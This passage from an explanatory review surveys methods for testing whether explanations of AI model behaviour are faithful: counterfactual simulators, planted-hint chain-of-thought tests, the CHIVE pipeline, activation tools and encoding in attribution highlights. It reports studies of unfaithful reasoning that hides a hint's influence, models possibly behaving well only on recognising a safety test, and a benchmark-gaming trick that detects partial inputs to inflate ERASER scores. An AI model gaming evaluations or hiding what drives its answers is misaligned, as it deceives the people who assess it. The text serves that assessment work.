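| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

An outsider's explanation therefore provides roughly nine tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 models, the other tenth is about 4 points of normalized gain. Simulators were wrong on a little under 30% of cases without explanations, so those 4 points amount to roughly one extra correct prediction in 100.

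The difference is small but consistent, and it is statistically significant in all five families. One pair of cases shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the second case, she had more years at the company and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five simulators correctly predicted each model's second answer when given that model's explanation, and all five were wrong when given the other model's.

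Mayne and colleagues interpret the remainder as evidence of *privileged information*, which is information about the target model that nobody could get from its inputs and outputs alone. Part of the remainder could come from the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advantage did not grow steadily as the team allowed more reasoning.

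A simpler account is that if a model tends to treat years of service as important, that tendency will affect both its predictions and anything it writes about an employee. Its explanation would then help simulators even if the model had no access to how it reached that particular answer. The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they had not studied the target model and were explaining their own answers, which happened to match. An outsider who had seen a thousand of the model's predictions might have noticed the emphasis on years of service and written explanations that helped simulators just as much. The control shows that a model's own explanations contain information specific to it, but not that an observer would be unable to get that information.

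The nine tenths can also be interpreted in more than one way. Language models may rely on much the same considerations, in which case another model's explanation can be accurate about the target model. Or the explanation may cue the simulator to stick to the original answer. In cases where the target model's answer stayed the same, the five simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A good explanation could reduce these errors by showing that the altered features don't matter, but any confident argument for the original answer could also reduce them.

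The swapped control can't separate these possibilities, because the replacement argues for the same answer about the same case. It would help to add the score of a simulator that always repeats the original answer, and a control that shuffles explanations only among cases with the same answer, so that the simulator reads a confident argument about a different case.

### When simulators can decline to guess

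In January 2026, Hong and Roth ran a similar comparison for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They asked three language models questions from StrategyQA, then had simulators predict the models' answers to follow-up questions. As in Mayne and colleagues' study, the simulators knew the original answer whether or not they saw the explanation.

The explanations seemed to help AI simulators considerably, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. But these simulators could reply that they were unable to guess, and the main accuracy figure counts such replies as errors. The table shows one typical condition, in which the target model, GPT-4, explained itself step by step and also wrote the follow-up questions.

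| Simulator | Explanation | Questions it answered | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

Most of the improvement came from simulators answering more often. A simulator that declines to answer a yes-or-no question scores zero, while random guessing would be right half the time. Replacing each refusal with a random guess would cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain from 33 points to 16, and GPT-4.1's from 15 to 7. The true gain may be smaller still, because a simulator that declines to answer might do better than chance if it had to guess.

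The 28 human volunteers had to answer every question, as in Hase and Bansal's study. They predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy before they saw the explanations and 63.4% afterwards, a gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their comments show that some applied a criterion from the explanation to the follow-up question, while others abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

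The study provides some evidence that explanations do more than push simulators towards the original answer. In most conditions, the AI simulators repeated that answer less often once they had the explanation, especially when it was factually wrong. Mayne and colleagues' simulators had the opposite fault of expecting too many changes, which explanations also reduced. A cue that always favoured the original answer would not explain both results.

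### What a new input does not fix

When the two inputs are too similar, an explanation has little to add. One of Mayne and colleagues' pairs describes the same breast-cancer patient twice, with the tumour in a different part of the same breast, and nearly any simulator will repeat the original answer. Hong and Roth found the same problem with follow-up questions that only replaced a word, such as "all" with "some". Their volunteers predicted 82% of those answers without an explanation and 84% with one.

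Predicting a model's answers on more distant inputs requires knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator also needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The accuracy of the prediction might then depend on the simulator's general knowledge rather than on the explanation. Chen and colleagues told their human judges to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because asking the model about every missing fact would take too long. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the cases to differ in up to one, then three, then five features, the normalized gain fell at each step.

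Explanations have less room to improve a strong simulator's predictions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 78% and 79% of answers without explanations and gained about 5 points from them. The three weaker simulators started between 65% and 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. Normalized by the room for improvement, the gains are about 23% for the stronger pair and 33% to 36% for the others, so the difference is smaller but remains. The comparison is rough because the stronger pair made far fewer predictions.

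Normalizing also magnifies errors when the baseline is high. If a simulator is right 95% of the time without explanations, a rise of one percentage point by chance is a normalized gain of 20%. From a baseline of 70%, the same rise is a gain of about 3%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy with and without explanations alongside the normalized gain.

Finally, some target models do not give the same answer every time, which limits how much any explanation can help predict their answers. Mayne and colleagues put the same questions to two models repeatedly and calculated the normalized gain a perfect simulator would get by always predicting the model's most common answer. This maximum was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were almost equal, at 36% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma, but Qwen's was 46% of its maximum and Gemma's was 38%.

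A faithful explanation can score poorly because of this instability. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but a simulator could not use it to predict the next answer. To give such an explanation credit, the evaluator would have to sample the target model's answer many times and collect probabilities from the simulator instead of a single guess.

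## Writing counterfactual questions that do not give away their answers

The wording of a counterfactual question can give away its answer, as "a spotless record" did in the loan example. Evaluators can prevent this in two main ways. They can make the same change in every item, so that its wording never varies, or have someone who does not know the result describe each change.

### Planted hints

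The most common fixed change is a planted hint. A language model answers a multiple-choice question with and without an extra line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If it picks B only when the line is there, the hint probably caused the choice. In that case, the usual scoring rule counts the model's reasoning as faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful otherwise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes and disputes this rule. Turpin and colleagues proposed the planted-hint design in 2023. Later studies mostly vary what the hint says and keep it in the user's message, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

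An evaluator who plants a hint knows the cause in advance. But every item then has the same possible cause and the same expected effect, so a respondent who notices the pattern can answer without reading the questions.

In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, a target model judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, after the user had given an opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then read the exchange and explained the verdict. It attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in every case, including the half in which the target model would have reached the same verdict without it. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, but it would have scored 100% on a test containing only verdicts that the opinion had changed. Opus did better when asked directly whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the target, Opus answered "yes"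 in 67% of the cases where the verdict did change and 12% of those where it did not.

Including cases where the hint made no difference can introduce another cue. In a second test, the team added hints to exam questions, each pointing to a random option, sometimes the correct one. When the hint made no difference, the model's answer was more likely to be correct, so a reader who knew the subject could use correctness to guess whether the hint had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues say this probably contributed to Opus's good results. Earlier studies often avoided the problem by hinting only at wrong answers, but the larger of the team's two target models rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently.

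The choice of hint also affects the score. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning a Claude Sonnet model judged faithful ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% across hint types. The judging method mattered too. For hints that tested whether the model would defer to someone's opinion, Sonnet classified 53.9% as faithful, while an automatic pipeline classified 97.3% as faithful.

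Success on a hint test can still involve more than recognising the template. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without the hint, using labels based on its behaviour before training. The training also shifted that behaviour slightly, so some labels no longer matched it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model favoured the one that fit its new behaviour 79% of the time, although imitating the labels would have favoured the old one. The model did this only when training also kept its behaviour close to the original. Guo and colleagues call their setting deliberately narrow because they trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue.

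### From hints to more varied questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a simulator could predict their answer to a changed question. In one version, the question was changed by removing a planted hint. In the other, a language model wrote a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Training raised the score by 35 points with hints and 2 points with related questions.

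Both figures are in the paper, but they use different scales. The 2 points are ordinary accuracy. The 35 points are a rise in the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers the simulator catches × share of other answers it correctly clears)

Suppose hints change 20% of a model's answers and the simulator never raises a false alarm. If the simulator catches 80% of the changed answers instead of 20%, its G-mean rises from 45% to 89%, but its accuracy rises only from 84% to 96%. The real difference between the two settings is therefore probably smaller than the difference between 35 and 2.

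Only part of the gain on related questions came from better reasoning. On two of four datasets, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning over seeing only the original answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. There was no gain on a fifth dataset, MMLU, which consists of general exam questions.

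The reasoning that worked with hints followed its own template. Hase and Potts had a model rewrite unhelpful reasoning to argue for the answer the model gave without the hint, then say it would defer to the hint. After training, one model wrote that it would answer (A) to a legal question but would defer to a Stanford professor who thought the answer was (B). The simulator had to predict the answer without the professor's opinion, so it could copy "(A)" from the explanation. This is more informative than "I rejected this", because the model could have been wrong about what it would otherwise have answered. But the format suits only questions about removing a hint, and the gains did not transfer between hints and related questions. Training also raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

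Knowing the form of the test helped even without training. Hase and Potts told one model that a simulator would try to predict its answer to a version of the question that might add or remove hints. This raised the G-mean by 11.1 points, more than a prompt that asked for faithful reasoning with nothing important left out. They take the result as a sign that models can partly report what influences them. It could also reflect test-wiseness, since the model could learn from the prompt what kind of information would score well.

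Recognising a template may explain the weaker results on related questions, but those questions may also have asked about things the explanation had no reason to mention. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the hint in the new question instead of the original one. The model had to explain in advance how it would treat a hint it had not seen, and it could only guess which one was coming. If it discussed a comment marking the correct answer and the new question quoted a professor, its reasoning did not help the simulator. Similarly, a related question can change almost anything, and no explanation of reasonable length can cover every possibility.

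Hase and Potts also tried to select related questions on which the simulator and the target model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not predict the target's answer just by solving the question. When a question has only two options, this can create a new cue, because a simulator that guesses the selection rule can give the opposite of its own answer.

### Finding a cause before writing the question

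Karvonen and colleagues designed a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then looks for its cause. For evaluation data, it works as follows:

1. The target model responds to each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
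3. An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour has changed. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The earlier example of the random-number function came from one investigation. The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Changing the parameter names to neutral ones nearly eliminated the error, and other edits narrowed down the cause.

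| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names become neutral ("a" and "b") | 3% |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% |
| Names become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function appears without the surrounding code | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks the model to find bugs | 43% |

The error was common only when both names suggested limits. The surrounding code made little difference, and a comment explaining the parameters did not help much.

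CHIVE turns each investigation into up to four claims, two true and two false. Each claim describes the behaviour and its usual rate, then predicts that a specified edit would change that rate by at least 30 points. The predictor, which plays the simulator's role, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Most of the safeguards in this process have counterparts in the rules for exam questions.

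| Rule for exam questions | Safeguard in CHIVE |
|---|---|
| The wording must not reveal the key | A model that does not know the result describes the edit |
| Only one answer can be defensible | Edits in true claims moved the rate by at least 50 points, and those in false claims by at most 15 |
| Wrong options must be plausible | False claims come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing |
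| The key must not favour one position | The team balances true and false claims |
| Each question must test one thing | The team drops edits that change several things at once |
| Someone must check the key | An agent repeats each experiment from its description, and the team drops claims that fail |

The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the answers less likely to be wrong by chance. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points. An edit with a measured effect of 28 points could easily have a true effect of 35, so a single cut-off at 30 would misclassify many claims.

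For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Keeping only concrete mechanisms and balancing the answers left 1,637. The checks for reproducibility and single changes reduced these to 1,294 and made the balance slightly uneven, with 682 true claims and 612 false ones.

### Results for tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that produce information from a model's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. One predictor saw only the conversation and the claim, and the others could also query a tool up to five times. The score was *AUROC*, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

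| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions. When the team varied the number of queries and the amount of text each one returned, the change for Opus ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was statistically significant. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B as the target model and with all the claims that the quality checks had removed.

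The tools changed the predictors' answers, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If 80% of the claims had been false, the same shift would have raised overall accuracy from about 74% to 77%, making the tool look useful.

In one case, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was the default value for a different tool in the prompt, and Gemma stopped using it when the team changed that default. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without those descriptions, the predictor had identified the default as the only place the name appeared and had leaned towards the right answer.

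The autoencoder's texts often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Another model found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the conversation-only predictions changed AUROC by just 0.001.

The tools may still be useful despite these results. One of the study's authors, commenting on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, argues that the test favours methods that use only inputs and outputs, because every answer comes from editing a prompt. The tools may help more with questions that editing prompts cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a safety test. But Karvonen and colleagues also note that most case studies of these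 tools in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, do not report what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, which would serve as an input-only baseline.

### Could a reader have guessed the cause?

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that people can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported finding the causes of all four with natural language autoencoders. In one of the four, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

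The team described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model did this ten times per behaviour. For each of the eight pairs of model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts, and for six of the pairs it was there in all ten. Both models' training data predated the publication of the causes, so neither model could have memorised them.

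A model can include the right cause among three guesses without being able to identify which guess is right, and CHIVE tests the ability to identify it. The guessing test also had no blind writer, as CHIVE does. The people who described the behaviours knew the causes, so the details they chose may have helped the models.

### Results for trained models

Karvonen and colleagues also used the investigations to train models to judge claims about their own behaviour. The models improved substantially on new investigations and scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

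Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The team gave the explanations to five simulators of different strengths and had them judge the claims. The explanations did not help before training, but afterwards they helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest less accurate, because the target models gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped, but their target models were mostly classifying structured records, while CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

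The team found no sign of privileged information. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found the opposite with the same two models on a planted-hint test. Qwen correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its own answer 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same task.

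Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or more varied questions may require more training before it appears. On a hint test, a model can quickly learn how often the target follows hints, so any private knowledge would show up sooner.

### Cues that may remain

In CHIVE, the model that describes an edit does not see the result, but the model that selects the edit does. Opus 4.8 chose two experiments that revealed the most about the cause and two that ruled out plausible alternatives, so it had to know their results. The edits in true claims might therefore tend to replace the words most closely connected with the behaviour, while those in false claims remove background material or add a reminder. A predictor could learn this pattern without reading the conversation.

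The usual rate of the behaviour, which appears in every claim, may also hint at the answer. A true claim requires an edit that changes this rate by at least 50 points. If a behaviour usually occurs 40% of the time, eliminating it changes the rate by only 40 points, so only an edit that raises the rate to at least 90% can produce a true claim. Any edit with little effect can produce a false one. Claims with low starting rates may therefore be false more often than others.

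The description of the behaviour can also point to the cause. In the random-number case, the description mentions treating the "max" parameter as the upper limit, which suggests to readers, before they reach the edit, that the name matters. The model that wrote this description had not seen any experiments, but it could still have guessed the cause.

A claim-only baseline, in which the predictor sees the claim but not the conversation, would measure the combined effect of these cues, but the paper does not report one. An evaluator should also train a predictor on claims alone, because Chandak and colleagues' options-only model detected far more cues after training than before.

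Such cues alone would not explain why the tools failed to help, because every predictor saw the same claims. The cues could have left the tools less room to improve predictions, but the tools also failed to help on a harder set of claims about a reasoning model, where the conversation-only predictor had been unsure.

The results for trained models are more vulnerable because Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 claims from the same pipeline, enough to learn how it selects edits. On the full set of claims, before any quality checks, the trained models slightly outperformed Opus, mainly where the cause was vague. They may have learned patterns in the target model's behavior, in the pipeline's edits, or both. Llama's success at predicting Qwen is compatible with any of these explanations.

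The planted-hint tests provide better evidence that the models learned something about behaviour, because every claim in them concerns the same edit, removing the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the user's opinion would change every verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change for 82% of the verdicts that did change and 9% of those that did not, although its training had not targeted hints.

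Future versions of the test could reduce the selection cue by choosing experiments at random from those that meet the thresholds, then matching true and false claims on the kind of edit and the starting rate. This would produce fewer claims, and some would be less interesting than the ones Opus picked.

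## Scoring explanations that highlight parts of the input

Some explanations only mark parts of the input, such as words in a review or pixels in a photograph. An *extracted rationale* is a set of words or a passage that a model picks out. An attribution scores each part of the input, and the evaluator usually keeps only the highest-scoring few per cent, so it too becomes a selection of parts.

### Keeping or removing the highlighted parts

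The usual test gives a second model either the highlighted parts alone or the input without them, and checks whether it can still predict the output. If the highlights are good, the model should succeed with only the highlighted parts and fail when they are removed. Many evaluators add or remove parts step by step, in order of importance, and plot how the predictions change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these insertion and deletion curves a standard tool.

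The second model plays the simulator's role. If it is the target model itself, it has to read inputs with parts removed, which it never saw in training. Its accuracy may then fall because the inputs look strange, whatever the removed parts contained. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which trains a new model on inputs with the parts already removed. This makes such inputs familiar, but it also gives the new model thousands of examples from which to learn what the pattern of removed parts reveals.

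Like RORA, most experiments on this subject ask for the dataset's correct answer, or *label*, and not for a target model's output.

### A code in the choice of parts

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a simple way to cheat. One model highlights a full stop in every film review it classifies as positive and a comma in every review it classifies as negative. A second model, given this code, can recover the verdict every time from the highlighted mark alone. Most reviews contain both marks, so only the first model's choice of mark conveys the verdict.

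Training can produce such a code without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined methods that train two models together. A *selector* sees the whole input and picks a few parts, and a *predictor* names the label from those parts. The easiest way for the pair to be accurate with few parts is for the selector to classify the input itself and signal the result by which parts it picks. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many parts as classes, the best-scoring pair never needs more than one part.

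Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and only 10 classes, so the choice of even one pixel can encode the class. When a method called L2X could pick only one pixel per image, its predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

A selector can also leave out a part of the input that determines which other parts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. When a selector highlights the scan or the X-ray on this basis, its choice reveals the troponin result, so it can leave out troponin itself. In artificial datasets where a switch like this always mattered, L2X highlighted the switch in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and another method, INVASE, did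 so in 38% to 47%.

### Evaluators trained on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X to detect these codes. They train it on inputs in which each part has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the pattern of gaps is unrelated to the label. They then give EVAL-X the parts that a selector chose. Because EVAL-X was not trained with the selector, it could not have learned the selector's code. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random subsets in the same way.

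| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on digits | Accuracy of EVAL-X from the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With L2X's single pixel, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. Similarly, on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's own predictor was right 75.0% of the time and EVAL-X 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the highlights were enough for a diagnosis, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. Their ranking shows that REAL-X's highlights made medical sense, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

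Hsia and colleagues then passed the EVAL-X test with highlights that used no information from the target model except its predicted label. For each film review, they highlighted the words most typical of that label, judged by how much more often each word occurred in training reviews with that label than in the others. Jethani and colleagues had expected encoding to cause a sharp drop in accuracy under EVAL-X, and Hsia and colleagues set the cutoff at a drop of 10%. The target model's accuracy was 92.5%.

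| Tokens highlighted (words or pieces of words) | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X caught the highlights of one and five tokens, but those of ten or more passed.

The team's other method was to query the evaluator, EVAL-X. Anyone with access to it can try the words of a review one at a time until one produces the desired verdict, and highlight that word. To do this without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same data and combined their votes. The resulting highlights passed the cutoff at 50 tokens and above.

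Highlights chosen by word counts are related to the label, but they don't explain the model's prediction. A word like "superb" is more common in positive reviews, so EVAL-X should predict a positive label from it. But this method would highlight "superb" even if the model had based its prediction on the director's name. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words are associated with the label, not whether the model used them.

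### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers all these cases. An explanation consists of the parts it selects and the values of those parts. It is *encoding* if someone who already knows the values would learn more about the label from the fact that the explainer selected them. In symbols, y is the label, v a set of parts, a their values, and E equals 1 if the explainer selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

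y and E are dependent, given that the parts v have the values a

An explanation is encoding if the choice of what to highlight reveals information that the highlighted content doesn't. The punctuation code is encoding because the explainer's choice of the full stop reveals the verdict, even though a full stop in a review is no evidence of the verdict. The explanation that highlights the heart scan and leaves out troponin is also encoding, because the choice of the scan reveals a blood result that the scan doesn't show. A method that always highlights the first ten words may be useless, but it cannot encode because its choice never varies.

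The definition also covers highlights like those of Hsia and colleagues. In the invented review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", "terrible" is more typical of negative reviews than "not great" is. An explainer can use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then highlight "terrible", which describes the day.

To detect encoding, Puli and colleagues train a classifier to guess from the highlighted values whether the explainer would have selected those parts. If the classifier does better when it also knows the label, the choice and the label are linked. Their ENCODE-METER measures the strength of this link as *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only if the explanation does not encode. Their overall score subtracts it from the EVAL-X score, which here is the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives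 to the label:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

The team set the penalty weight α to 20 and tested the score on images made of four patches. Two patches were plain colours and two were photographs of a cat or a dog. The colour determined which photograph supplied the label. Higher scores in the table are better, and EVAL-X would score −0.69 if it gave each label a probability of one half.

| Highlights | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
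|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The photograph that counts, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the likelier label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding explanation. EVAL-X ranked the best non-encoding explanation first but placed two encoding explanations above the fixed photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranked every encoding explanation below both the best non-encoding explanation and the fixed photograph.

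This ranking depends on what one thinks explanations are for. Someone who wants to know which animal determined the label may find the right photograph without the colour more useful than a photograph that is irrelevant half the time. Puli and colleagues object that such an explanation hides the colour even though the colour affected it, and a reader may conclude that the colour doesn't matter.

They also found encoding in REAL-X, the method designed to avoid it. When REAL-X could highlight only one patch, it always chose the photograph that counted and left out the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, REAL-X had always highlighted the switch, but it could select as many parts as it needed. A tight limit on an explanation's length can therefore bring encoding back, because EVAL-X scores the photograph higher than the colour.

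Language models can also encode when they highlight their own input. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 a set of short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to name the sentiment and select every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

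STRIPE-X depends on how well its classifiers estimate these probabilities. A small error in ENCODE-METER can give a non-encoding explanation a low score when α is large, and some encoding explanations will score well when α is small.

### Filling the holes left by removal

In a removal test, the shape of the hole can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task where the class is the side of the image on which an object appears. A good method highlights the object, but removing it leaves a hole on the same side, and a retrained model can learn to predict the class from the hole. The model's accuracy doesn't fall, so the good method gets a bad score.

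One experiment tested how much the holes left by removed pixels reveal about an image's class. A classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but was given only black-and-white masks marking the pixels that an attribution method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

Rong and colleagues' remedy is *imputation*, which fills a hole with plausible content. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, whereas earlier tests used one fixed colour. This made the results more consistent. Methods that rank well when the most important pixels are removed first should usually also rank well when the least important are removed first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the correlation between these two rankings of eight methods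 was −0.01, and with imputation it was 0.61. Imputation also made retraining almost unnecessary, which cut the computing time to about 1% of ROAR's. The team called their test ROAD (Remove and Debias).

The rankings still disagreed somewhat, and a detector could find some of the filled pixels. Averaging neighbours also suits photographs better than text, because the words on either side of a gap have no average. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead avoids holes by starting from a tampered input and restoring the highlighted parts from a clean copy.

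In the cat and dog test, the colour determines which photograph counts, but an explanation that highlights only that photograph and omits the colour still gets a perfect score on the removal test. Removing the photograph leaves the colour and an irrelevant photograph, which together reveal nothing about the label. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens even when the evaluator deletes the highlighted parts without leaving a marker in their place.

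A developer who controls the target model can cheat more directly. Hsia and colleagues manipulated two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight text. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and *sufficiency* compares its confidence on those words alone with its confidence on the whole text. They added a detector that recognised whether the input was a complete review, only the highlights or only the remainder. Complete reviews still went to the original model, so its predictions and highlights stayed the same. For the other two kinds of input, the detector set the confidence to the value that would score best.

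With highlights based on the model's attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With random highlights it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 scored by LIME's highlights on the unmodified model. The trick works because partial reviews are easy to tell from complete ones, so filling in the missing words convincingly should make the trick harder.

### Highlights made with the true answer

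In many popular attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, the user names a class and the method scores each part of the input for that class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that if the user names the true label, the highlighted parts can predict that label better than the complete input does.

The proof uses a case that can be illustrated with loans. Suppose each applicant has two scores. The first is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the second is always 0.5. The chance that an applicant repays is the average of the two scores. For applicants with a first score of 0.2, this chance is (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 35%, so 35 out of 100 will repay and 65 will default.

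The explainer knows who repaid and may highlight one score per applicant. It highlights the 0.2 for those who defaulted. An evaluator who sees the 0.2 estimates a 65% chance of default, the same as if they had seen both scores. The explainer highlights the 0.5 for those who repaid. An evaluator who sees only the 0.5 knows nothing about the first score except that it averages 0.5, so they estimate a 50% chance of repayment.

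| Applicants | What happened | Probability of this from both scores | Probability of this from the highlighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Repaid | 35% | 50% |
| 65 | Defaulted | 65% | 65% |

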